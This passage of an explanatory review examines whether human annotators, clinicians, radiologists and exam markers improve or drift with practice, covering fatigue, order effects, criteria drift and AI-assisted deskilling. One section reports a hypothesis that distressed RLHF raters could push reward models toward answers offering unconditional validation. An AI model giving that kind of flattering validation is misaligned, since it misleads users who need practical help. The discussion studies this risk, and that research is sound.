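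### What else changed between the rounds

A gain in accuracy, even if proven, could have come from the calibration session rather than from labelling 174 texts. The annotators attended this session after the first 30 texts, and the researchers answered questions and cleared up technical misunderstandings. The researchers avoided discussing any particular text, but their answers could still have changed how people applied the labels. A control group that attended the session and labelled the 30 texts twice, without the main job in between, would have separated the effect of the session from that of practice.

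Such a group would also have shown how much people gained from rereading the same texts. The annotators could no longer see their old labels, and at least two weeks and 174 other texts came between the two readings, so they probably didn't remember many individual answers, but they may have remembered the stories. Someone who already knows how a dialogue ends can read it faster and notice a consequence they missed before, without being any better at judging a new one. Rereading could explain much of the extra detail, but it can't fully explain the faster work, because annotators also sped up during the main job, when every text was new.

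Where people did remember their old labels, the 65% retention rate overstates their consistency.

The annotators felt more competent and confident after the repeat round, and most of the five interviewed said they had become faster and better at detecting manipulation. But on a standard workload questionnaire, the annotators rated the work as more demanding than before and their own performance as worse. The researchers suggest that learning had made them more aware of their mistakes. One interviewee said the later texts felt more ambiguous. Without a measure of accuracy, we can't tell whether the annotators' confidence or their doubt was more justified.

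*How Annotation Trains Annotators* also tests the labels by giving them to AI models. The researchers showed the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled texts as examples and asked it to label the texts from the main job. They scored its answers by dividing the number of techniques on both the model's list and the annotators' list by the number on either. With 30 examples, the model scored 0.521 using labels from the first round and 0.536 using labels from the repeat round. With three examples, the difference was only 0.001. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 0.268 to 0.275 when the researchers trained it on the later labels.

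These gains are small, and they depend on how the researchers combined the annotators' answers. They appeared when three of the five annotators had to mark a technique for it to count as present. When two were enough, the rounds did not differ meaningfully.

The test also has a more basic limitation, which is that the same 25 people produced both the examples and the answers used to score the model. The first round took place before the calibration session, and the main job and the repeat round came after it. If the session led annotators to adopt a mistaken rule about what counts as flattery, the mistake would appear in both the main and repeat labels, and a model that copied it would score higher. The result shows that the later labels were closer to those from the main job, which could mean that the annotators had become more accurate or only that they had settled into a habit.

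### Checking annotators against an expert

In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) analysed a project in which professional annotators looked for 22 persuasion techniques in memes. Two people labelled each meme separately, then met with a third to agree on the final labels. Each week an expert in argumentation relabelled about 100 of these memes, reported the errors and met the team to discuss them. The larger of two teams worked this way for 13 weeks. The expert's labels provided an outside standard, which the 25-person study lacked.

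The correlation from week to week between annotators' agreement with each other and their correctness, judged against the expert's labels, was low and not significant. Discussion did bring the labels closer to the expert's. Agreement with the expert, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 for individual annotators and from 0.46 to 0.61 for the versions they settled on together.

Bassi and colleagues compared the larger team's errors in week 1, before anyone had received feedback, with those in later weeks. The difference was significant in weeks 3 and 4 and over weeks 2 to 13 as a whole, but not in week 2. They conclude that the expert's feedback improved the work. The result for week 3 is hard to interpret because they also report that incorrect labels peaked that week for some techniques.

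This is better evidence of rising accuracy than a change in agreement or confidence would be, but it doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of feedback. From week 2 onwards, the annotators had more of both, and no comparison team worked without the expert. The errors also come from the versions the team agreed on, so the team may have become better at discussing memes without any individual becoming better at labelling them.

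Across both teams, the expert found 1,102 techniques that the annotators had missed, 706 unjustified labels and 193 cases where they had marked the right words with the wrong technique. Unjustified labels tended to surge for a particular technique and then fall after a feedback session. Some of that fall would have happened without feedback, since an unusually bad week is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. Missed techniques declined less, and the annotators overlooked common ones, such as loaded language and name-calling, throughout the project.

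Bassi and colleagues suggest that annotators applied unjustified labels because they misunderstood definitions, which an expert can explain, but that they missed techniques partly because of overload and lapses of attention as well. Practice without an expert would probably reduce missed techniques even less. Annotators can return to the guidelines when they are unsure about a label, but they have no reason to look again if they see nothing manipulative in a meme.

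## What makes raters worse, or shifts their standards, as work goes on?

A rater's later labels can differ from their earlier ones because the rater makes more random errors or because their standard has shifted. In the second case, the rater may be consistent within each day but flag fewer posts on Tuesday than on Monday.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate growing random error from a shift in standards. Suppose a rater forms an impression of how hateful each post is. Impressions of harmless posts average 0 and impressions of hateful posts average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater flags anything above 1. If random error grows, the impressions spread more widely, say to a standard deviation of 1.5. A stricter standard for flagging raises the cut-off, say to 1.5, and a looser one lowers it, say to 0.5.

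| Rater | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Accuracy if half of posts are hateful | Accuracy if a tenth are hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| More random error | 75% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Stricter standard | 69% | 7% | 81% | 91% |
| Looser standard | 93% | 31% | 81% | 72% |

When raters make more random errors, they get worse at judging both hateful and harmless posts. If their standard shifts instead, they get better on one kind and worse on the other, and the effect on accuracy depends on how common hateful posts are. We therefore can't tell which change took place from a study that reports only accuracy, or only how often raters flag posts.

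### Fatigue, vigilance and satisficing

Random error can grow because raters get tired, in which case a break should help, or because what they are looking for is rare. People who monitor for long stretches tend to miss more signals as time goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A rater who checks hundreds of harmless answers for one dangerous one is doing this kind of monitoring.

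Raters may also put in less effort. Satisficing means settling for a good enough answer without weighing all the options. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people do this more as a survey gets longer. A rater comparing two long answers, for example, might read only the first paragraph of each. Rest alone may not fix this, because the rater is able to read further but has decided not to.

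Large declines in accuracy seem to be rare in short, easy jobs. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for them in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers sorted small pictures into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". Each worker labelled 200 pictures, with ten attention checks mixed in, and average accuracy was 94.9%. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 pictures with their accuracy on the last 100. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%), nine of whom had passed the attention checks.

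Some of the 18 may have been unlucky. If all the workers had a constant accuracy of 94.9%, chance would produce a drop this large in about one of them. Weaker workers' scores vary more, so someone with a constant accuracy of 80% would have about a 3% chance of such a drop. A few of the 18 answered close to chance level for most of the session, which suggests that they were never really trying. But harder pictures don't explain the declines, because other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures.

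The analysis doesn't count how many workers gained more than 10 points, so it can't show whether large declines outnumber large gains. Even a count of both would be skewed towards declines, because anyone who got 90 or more of the first 100 right couldn't gain that much. It would also miss a small decline shared by everyone. If all 2,571 workers had become 2 points less accurate, few of them would have dropped by more than 10 points.

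The individual records also show that declines can take different forms. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for roughly 20 pictures and then recovered completely. That lapse alone would lower the worker's score for the second half by about 16 points, despite the full recovery. Mou and colleagues use such records to design a system that decides when to hand a case to a person. Such a system would misjudge this worker if it assumed steady fatigue.

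### Radiologists through the day

Radiologists do a harder version of raters' work, and hospitals record when they do it. A 2021 study by Vosshenrich and others, described by Mou and colleagues, compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions reviewed by senior staff. The drafts became less similar to the final versions over the working day, with some recovery around midday and less recovery later in the week. Recovery after a break is consistent with fatigue, but similar wording is only an indirect measure of a correct diagnosis. Mou and colleagues also had to exaggerate the pattern for it to affect decisions in their simulation.

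Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, examined the records of 197 radiologists who had taken a mammogram-reading test. In the study's largest contrast, which Mou and colleagues cite, readers correctly identified 82.74% of normal cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. There was one test record per radiologist, so this difference seems to be between different people. Those who read early may have differed from those who read later in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

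*Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), a conference paper on the same work, reports that the time of day mainly affected how well readers recognised normal images. General tiredness should also have made them miss more cancers, so this pattern looks more like a looser standard, with readers calling more images suspicious.

Standards appear to move the other way in Norway's screening programme. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2,937,312 mammogram readings by their position in a batch, adjusting for the time of day and for differences between radiologists. Both true and false positives became less common later in a batch. This matches the pattern for a stricter standard in the table, whereas more random error would have reduced true positives and increased false ones.

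Other results are mixed. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022) summarised a study in which less-experienced radiologists were more likely to ask for further breast imaging later in the day. In *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024), suspicion scores for 35,004 prostate scans, given on a five-point scale, rose by only 0.005 points per hour, or about 0.05 over a ten-hour day. A slightly different mix of patients in the afternoon could explain a change that small. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen and colleagues, 2023) found no statistically significant effect of the day or the time of day on reading X-rays of bones and joints, although a correction specifies that trainees made more errors on night shifts.

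These studies don't support using a single fatigue curve for every rater. They also cover hours and days, not longer periods. Hata and colleagues followed crowd workers for months and found that they stayed about as accurate as they were at the start.

### Does the order of items change the labels?

If raters see items in random order, the average label should be the same at every position. Beck and colleagues tested this with 908 American annotators, each of whom judged whether 50 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely to be called hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to be called offensive.

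Random clicking can't easily explain this. Annotators called roughly 30% of the tweets hateful and 60% offensive, so guessing should have moved both rates towards 50%, making hate labels more common and offensive labels less common. Instead, both became less common. Annotators may have become harder to shock after reading a lot of abuse, or they may have fallen into the habit of answering "no". Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom, partly because the effect showed no clear pattern across the five versions of the form they tried. They had no correct labels to compare with, so the later judgements could even have been more accurate.

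Beck and colleagues also acknowledge that everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same random order, so the study compares different tweets at different positions. They say they therefore can't test what caused the downward slope, and that a failure of the randomisation might have produced it. They also can't say what happens after 50 tweets, or with other languages and populations.

The shared order makes the result less certain than reported. There were 44,550 labels but only 3,000 tweets, so each position had 60 different tweets. The reported standard error of the hate speech slope (0.00015 per position) is about what results from treating all the labels as independent. If the share of annotators who call a tweet hateful has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tweets, the standard error should be nearer 0.0004. The slope was 0.00057, which could plausibly have arisen because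 milder tweets happened to fall more often at later positions.

The previous item can also affect how a rater labels the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, predicted each label from the worker's previous label while controlling for the expert's answer. In one task, workers read about two events and judged which had happened first. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, choosing one answer lowered the odds of choosing it again on the next item by about 43%, which would cut a 50% chance to about 36%. The workers may have expected the answers to alternate, as gamblers do when they think a run of reds makes black more likely. They may also have judged each item by contrast with the last.

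When workers scored machine translations on a 100-point scale, the influence ran in the opposite direction, and a high score tended to raise the next one. Among the better workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.044 standard deviations in the first third of a 100-sentence batch, 0.032 in the middle third and 0.015 in the last. Among workers whose scores had failed quality control, the effect rose from 0.179 at first to 0.225 at the end.

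Mathur and colleagues interpret the fall among better workers as learning, because people need time to settle on how to use the scale. The improvement within a session is real but small, and it counts against the idea that raters simply wear out. The workers with poor scores may not have tried hard enough to learn.

Averaging scores from more workers reduced the effect but didn't remove it. With one worker, a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. With 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12, because they all saw the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the workers' errors are independent and averaging can reduce them.

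### How a scale settles

Early scores can be unreliable even when a rater is fresh and careful. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) models a judge who scores candidates one at a time without knowing who will come next. The judge can compare each candidate only with the earlier ones, so the score depends on the candidate's position in the sequence as well as their quality.

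Suppose a judge who knows nothing about the field estimates where each candidate will finish, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If candidates appear in random order, the best estimate for one who ranks r-th from the bottom among the t seen so far is r/(t + 1). The first candidate always gets 0.5, even if they are the best of all. The best candidate would get about 0.91 if seen tenth and about 0.98 if seen fiftieth. The judge has used the same rule throughout, but someone who saw only the scores might think the judge had become more generous to excellent candidates.

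Real judges have some idea of what to expect, which reduces the problem. It returns when the pool changes, for example when a developer replaces a model with a better one. Raters who learned to use a ten-point scale on the old model's answers may give most of the new answers a nine, then gradually spread their scores out again.

Comparing two answers avoids part of this problem, because a rater who becomes equally harsh towards both will still choose the same one. But comparisons don't help if the rater's priorities change. Someone who begins to value brevity more than detail will choose differently on some pairs if shown them again.

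### When the material changes the standard

Raters may apply a category more or less readily depending on how often they see examples of it. Psychologists call it prevalence-induced concept change when a concept widens as its instances become rare. For example, a rater who used to see violent threats every few minutes might start to flag ordinary rudeness once the threats had nearly disappeared.

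A loosening standard could hide progress from a developer. In the example at the start of this section, a rater who sees equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts flags 50% of them. If the hateful share falls to 10% and the standard stays the same, the rater flags about 23%. If the standard loosens as in the table's last row, the rater flags 37%, so the flagged share falls by 13 percentage points instead of about 27.

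Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) planned for a possible shift in standards when they designed the annotation for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of them marked each of 1,000 uses of "rather than" in language technology research papers as annoying or legitimate. They found almost no uses from 2019 annoying, but kept some in the second batch because the share of a category in a sample can affect how readily annotators apply it (they cite Levari and others, 2018).

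To measure drift, Zamaraeva and colleagues hid 40 repeated items per annotator in each batch. One annotator gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%, and few items moved into or out of the "annoying" category. This is some reassurance that their standards held steady, but they found only about one item in ten annoying, so each set of 40 repeats would contain about four such items. With so few, a substantial change in how readily someone used the label could easily go unnoticed.

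Judging by the overall rates, the annotators' standards may have changed as they worked. The first annotator marked 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the original sample and 17.9% in a set labelled later, while the second annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The two sets came from different papers, which may explain some of the difference, but the first annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to certain uses. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that reading many examples, forming ideas about them and getting tired can all change what an annotator notices.

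Criteria drift occurs when people revise their criteria because of the items they are grading. Written instructions can't fully prevent it, because nobody can foresee every case. A rater might begin with the rule "prefer the more helpful answer", then see an answer that is very helpful but slightly dishonest and have to decide how much honesty matters. That decision will affect the rater's later judgements but not the ones already made.

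### When is a changed standard an improvement?

A new standard is better if it brings the labels closer to what the project is meant to measure. If raters first flag every insult and later learn to exclude quoted ones, their labels become more accurate for finding abusive authors but less accurate for removing insulting words from a children's website.

The balance of errors also matters. In the table, when a tenth of the posts are hateful, a stricter standard raises accuracy from 84% to 91% because most posts are harmless and fewer of them are flagged by mistake. But it also raises the share of hateful posts missed from 16% to 31%. That may be acceptable in a discussion forum. In a search for credible threats of violence, a looser standard could be right despite its lower accuracy if a missed threat does far more harm than a false alarm.

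Raters can look less reliable when they correct their standard, because their new labels disagree with their old ones. For example, a rater might make no random errors but misunderstand a rule that affects 10% of items, then learn the correct rule halfway through the job. Their accuracy rises from 90% to 100%. But if they label the early items again, they will change 10% of the labels, so their self-agreement will be only 90%. A manager who looked only at self-agreement might remove this rater, even though they no longer make errors.

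The early errors still remain in the dataset unless someone corrects them. If the rater in this example labels 1,000 items under each rule, about 100 labels in the first half will be wrong, and a model trained on all 2,000 items will learn from two conflicting rules. If the project records the date of each label and the version of the instructions, it can find such conflicts more easily and relabel the affected early items.

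Asking raters which of their two labels they prefer won't show which is better, because they will probably judge both by their current standard. Someone else can check which label better fits the project's purpose, preferably without knowing which came first. A label such as "annoying" records a personal reaction, so there may be no correct answer. The people running the project then have to decide whose reaction to measure, and after how much exposure. A reader who has just seen hundreds of examples may be a poor guide to how someone would react to the phrase for the first time.

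### Could distress change what raters prefer?

Some raters spend long periods reading about abuse, self-harm or violence. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that sustained distress could lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical advice. They present no evidence that this has happened in any RLHF project.

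On their argument, a modest shift could survive in a large dataset. The overall chance that raters prefer the validating answer changes by the fraction of comparisons they make while distressed, multiplied by the change in that chance when they are distressed. If distress affects 20% of comparisons and adds 15 percentage points in each, the overall preference rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would not remove this shift. A reward model that fitted the 53% exactly would score the validating answer about 0.12 higher than the other, and training a language model against that reward could enlarge the effect.

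Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. An estimate of a preference near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 points, more than twice the shift in the example. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

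The evidence for distress comes mostly from content moderation, where workers have reported heavy exposure to disturbing material with little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is much less evidence about people who compare AI answers. Even if they are distressed, they might not respond as the hypothesis predicts. They might become numb and prefer brisk answers, for example. Models could also become more validating because their developers want them to be.

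The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, covering trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. A pilot would first use three training stages of the open model Tülu 3 to check whether these measurements are reliable. By design, it doesn't test whether raters' distress caused any of these features. Another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated answers in Tülu 3's training, so a validating style in Tülu 3's answers could not be confidently traced to tired or distressed people.

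A more direct test would track the same raters over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters will increasingly prefer validating answers as their cumulative exposure to distressing content grows, but testing this requires records that companies keep private. A company could show raters the same pairs of answers before and after several weeks of such work, then compare the changes in their choices with those of colleagues who had spent as long on neutral material. Randomly assigning raters to the two kinds of work would strengthen the comparison, though deliberately exposing people to distressing content needs ethical review.

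## Do experts judge better after years of experience?

The longest annotation jobs that Hata and colleagues followed lasted nine months, and any learning seems to have happened in the first few tasks. Clinicians, radiologists and exam markers make judgements for decades, and researchers can check at least some of those judgements against a confirmed diagnosis, a patient's recovery or other markers' scores.

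Many studies compare juniors with seniors at a single point in time. This is quicker than following the same people for years, but it is open to selection effects. The seniors may also have trained in methods that are now out of date, and so look worse than the juniors even though each of them improved for years. Studies that follow the same people are less exposed to these problems, but they are rarer, and changes in the profession over the same period can be mistaken for effects of experience.

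### Comparing junior and senior clinicians

Clinicians tend to think that experience makes their judgement more accurate, but researchers had generally concluded that it doesn't. In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, Spengler, White and colleagues (2009) pooled research from 1970 to 1996 on 4,607 clinicians and found that experience improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12). If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly chosen inexperienced one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if experience made no difference.

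A follow-up using research from 1997 to 2010 on 6,685 clinicians gave a similar d of 0.16 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). The effect is therefore probably real, but these analyses count education as well as years of practice as "experience", so practice may account for only part of it.

Doctors with more years in practice often provide worse care. *Systematic review: the relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care* found only one study, 2% of the total, in which longer-serving doctors did better on every outcome, and concludes that they may be at risk of providing lower-quality care. This doesn't show that individual doctors get worse, since those with 30 years of practice also trained 30 years ago. If researchers measure quality by current guidelines, a doctor who still follows older ones will score badly even if they have become more skilled at applying them.

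Experience may matter more at the start of a career. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises research in which emergency physicians with more than 18 months' experience were less likely to make an error than those with less, while age made no difference. Doctors may improve quickly at first and slowly after that. This could explain both this result and the small effects elsewhere, since a doctor with 25 years' experience may be little better than one with five.

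### Following therapists for years

*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) is one of the largest studies to follow individuals. It used 18 years of records from a US university's counselling centre, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. Each therapist had 4.7 years of data on average, and the longest record covered nearly 18 years. Patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms and daily life before every session. The researchers measured how much each patient's score improved during treatment, then tested whether a therapist's later patients improved more than their earlier ones. The centre assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free slot, so it did not deliberately give experienced therapists the hardest cases.

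Patients in Goldberg and colleagues' study improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, comparable to results in clinical trials. But therapists' results got slightly worse with experience, by 0.012 standard deviations a year (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.021). The researchers translate this into one fewer successful outcome per 148 patients each year. The decline remained after they adjusted for the initial severity of patients' problems, the number of sessions, and each therapist's caseload, age and earlier experience. Therapists did get slightly better at keeping patients beyond the second session.

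The decline may not mean that therapists lost skill. Their later years at the centre were also later calendar years, so a gradual change in the students or the centre could have produced the same decline. Adjusting for the severity of patients' problems only partly addresses this. The finding that therapists did not generally improve is more secure.

Goldberg and colleagues also report that 39% of the therapists (67 of 170) improved, meaning that their individual trend lines sloped upwards. Most of these slopes are too uncertain to interpret. Half the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, and the slope for a therapist who saw 19 patients spread evenly over two and a half years would have a standard error of about 0.35 a year, nearly 30 times the average decline. In the researchers' main statistical model, which separates real differences from chance, therapists' true trends have a standard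 deviation of about 0.017 a year. If those trends follow a bell curve, only about a quarter of the therapists were improving.

Other studies also found little or no benefit from experience. Germer and colleagues (2022) replicated the analysis in *Does practice really make perfect?* and found largely no association between experience and outcome. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults* examined online treatment for depression, measuring symptoms on a scale from 0 to 27. In one trial, clients improved by 0.58 points less for every 100 clients their therapist had already treated. In another, the difference was 0.05 points and could easily have been due to chance.

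Practice might have helped mainly during training, before the data on many of these therapists began. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study of 23 trainees who got better at using helping skills and building relationships with patients during training. But their patients' symptoms did not improve more as training went on.

These studies measure treatment results, which are only an indirect sign of good judgement. Differences between therapists explained about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved, so even a substantial gain in a therapist's judgement might barely affect the outcome. The studies are better evidence against trusting therapists' own sense of progress. Most of the more than 4,000 therapists in a survey that Goldberg and colleagues cite felt they had kept developing throughout their careers. The surveyed therapists worked in more varied settings than the university therapists,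 so some may have been right. The annotators who spent four weeks labelling manipulation also felt more competent afterwards, though nobody had measured their accuracy.

The university therapists could see their patients' scores at any time, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience when they work deliberately on specific weaknesses, which ordinary practice rarely requires.

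### Finding cancers and avoiding false alarms

A radiologist can improve by detecting more cancers or by raising fewer false alarms, and researchers can usually measure false alarms more precisely. For *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), Molins, Macià and colleagues had 28 people read the same 200 mammograms. Twenty-one were radiologists with varying experience who read mammograms routinely, and the other seven did not. Thirty of the mammograms came from women with confirmed cancer. If a reader normally detects 80% of cancers, their measured detection rate on those 30 would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A false alarm rate of 20% on the 170 mammograms without cancer would have a standard error of about 3 points.

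Everyone read the same images, so easier cases couldn't explain a difference between the groups. But a difference could still arise if people who are good at reading mammograms are more likely to specialise in them, which may be the case.

Everyday screening is even more unbalanced than this test. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year sees only about ten cancers. Radiologists also tend to learn about their false alarms sooner than their missed cancers. Further tests soon show that a recalled woman is healthy, but a missed cancer may not come to light for a year or more, and another doctor may find it. We therefore expect practice to reduce false alarms sooner than it increases detection.

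Experience in reading one kind of medical image may also transfer only partly to another. *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training* tested British mammogram readers on a shortened form of breast MRI after one day of training. Those new to breast MRI were less accurate than experienced MRI readers, but they improved during the test. This is consistent with fast early learning on an unfamiliar task, even among people experienced in a related one.

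Radiologists can detect more cancers because they flag cases more readily, not because they have become more skilled. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read one set of mammograms with immediate feedback and then a second set. On the second set, their sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 11.4% higher, but their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 18.5% lower. Their ability to tell cancers from healthy cases, measured independently of how readily they flagged cases, also fell by 5.4%.

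They did get better at marking where a cancer was, so they may have learned something about what to look for. But the second set contained different mammograms, which may explain some of these changes.

### Do exam markers converge?

Exam markers' work is the most like raters' work, since they score writing or speech against written criteria. Few essays have an independently correct score, so researchers often compare markers with senior examiners or with each other. They also measure severity, which is how low a marker's scores are compared with other markers' for work of the same quality.

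Experienced markers are not always more accurate than novices. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that novices, experienced markers and team leaders scored an English essay from England's national examinations with similar accuracy, and that their accuracy changed in similar ways over time. The novices may have caught up during training before the marking began, or experience may have added little to the scoring guide. Within each group, however, individual markers' accuracy varied considerably over time.

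Experience seems to make people more consistent with themselves. Davis (2014) cites research by Lim and by Weigle in which essay markers became more internally consistent as they gained experience, but not necessarily more consistent with other markers. One of Weigle's studies was small, comparing eight experienced markers with eight teaching assistants who had never marked. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a marker who cares a lot about grammar and one who cares about originality can each learn to apply their own priorities more regularly without agreeing more with each other.

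Over longer periods, even a marker's severity can be unstable. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) tracked a large group of markers on the writing paper of a national English exam between 2002 and 2014. Individual markers' severity and consistency changed over time, which made it difficult, though not impossible, to predict how someone would mark the next exam from how they had marked the last.

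This makes it risky to correct for a rater's past severity. Suppose a marker scored essays two points too low last year, so the exam board adds two points to all their scores this year. If the marker has since become average in severity, every essay will get two points too many.

Markers may also become more similar in severity within a single round of marking. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated essay markers' severity in five successive periods and found that the markers drifted towards the mean. Chance can produce some of this apparent drift. If half the variation in the first period's estimates is due to chance, markers who first appear two points too harsh will, on average, appear only one point too harsh in the next period, even if none has changed. The markers' team leaders were also receiving feedback on drift,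 so the study doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

Even when individual markers are unstable, the average score may not change much. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring stayed relatively stable between rounds of tests, while the scoring of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay scoring became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed students' final scores by an estimated less than one point, on scales covering 432 to 582 points. The company has an interest in showing that test scoring is reliable, but the result is plausible because some markers' shifts cancel out others'.

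### Does skill last when AI helps with the work?

The people in these studies kept making the judgements themselves, but AI assistance could do part of that work for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen.

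The centres randomly switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

| Period and type of examination | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
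|---|---|---|
| Before the software, unassisted | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, unassisted | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, assisted | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection in unassisted examinations fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. The drop was about as large after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful difference.

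The study was observational, and all the centres adopted the software within three weeks of each other. There was no comparison group of similar centres that continued without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

Workload is one possibility. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

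The change in patients seems a more serious problem. People who came off the waiting list when capacity suddenly increased may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

The examinations done with AI assistance give some reason to suspect a broader change. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI assistance raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the software had added that much to the original rate, doctors using it would have found adenomas in about 36% of patients. They found them in 25.3%, slightly below their unassisted rate a few months earlier. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain the low rates both with and without the software.

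Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overestimated the benefit of AI. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, detection rates in the trials' unassisted examinations would have been unusually low, making AI look better by comparison. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also notes that recent studies in everyday practice have questioned how much the software helps. But even if the software added nothing, detection should have stayed at about 28.4%, unless the patients had changed or the doctors were also searching less carefully when it was on. The 3-point shortfall is small enough to be due to chance, so it is not conclusive.

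The drop was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If both groups had kept their original rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later patients, about 26 of them seen by the five women. Detection also tended to fall furthest at the centres with the highest original rates. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good one. Because so much of the change came from a few people, another group of 19 doctors could easily give a different result.

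Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors had not simply lost a skill through lack of use. They still did nearly half of their examinations without the software, and people with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI assistance, and another in which physicians detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support.

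A doctor who has stopped searching carefully could start again as soon as they noticed the problem, but one who has lost the skill would need retraining. To tell which has happened, researchers could withdraw the software completely and see how quickly detection recovered. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in different periods.

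In a similar trial, randomly chosen raters could spend several weeks seeing an AI model's suggested label before choosing their own, while the rest worked without suggestions. Both groups would then label the same gold items unaided. If the raters who had seen suggestions did worse at first but recovered within a day, reduced effort would be a more likely explanation than lost skill. A slower recovery would suggest lost skill.

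## Do feedback and training improve raters where practice alone does not?

Therapists can treat patients for years, with regular information about the patients' progress, and still get no better results. In 1980 the psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued that people are wrong to expect experience to improve judgement. Many signs that people rely on are only loosely related to what they are judging, and Brehmer's review of experiments found several biases that stop people from using the information experience provides in such situations.

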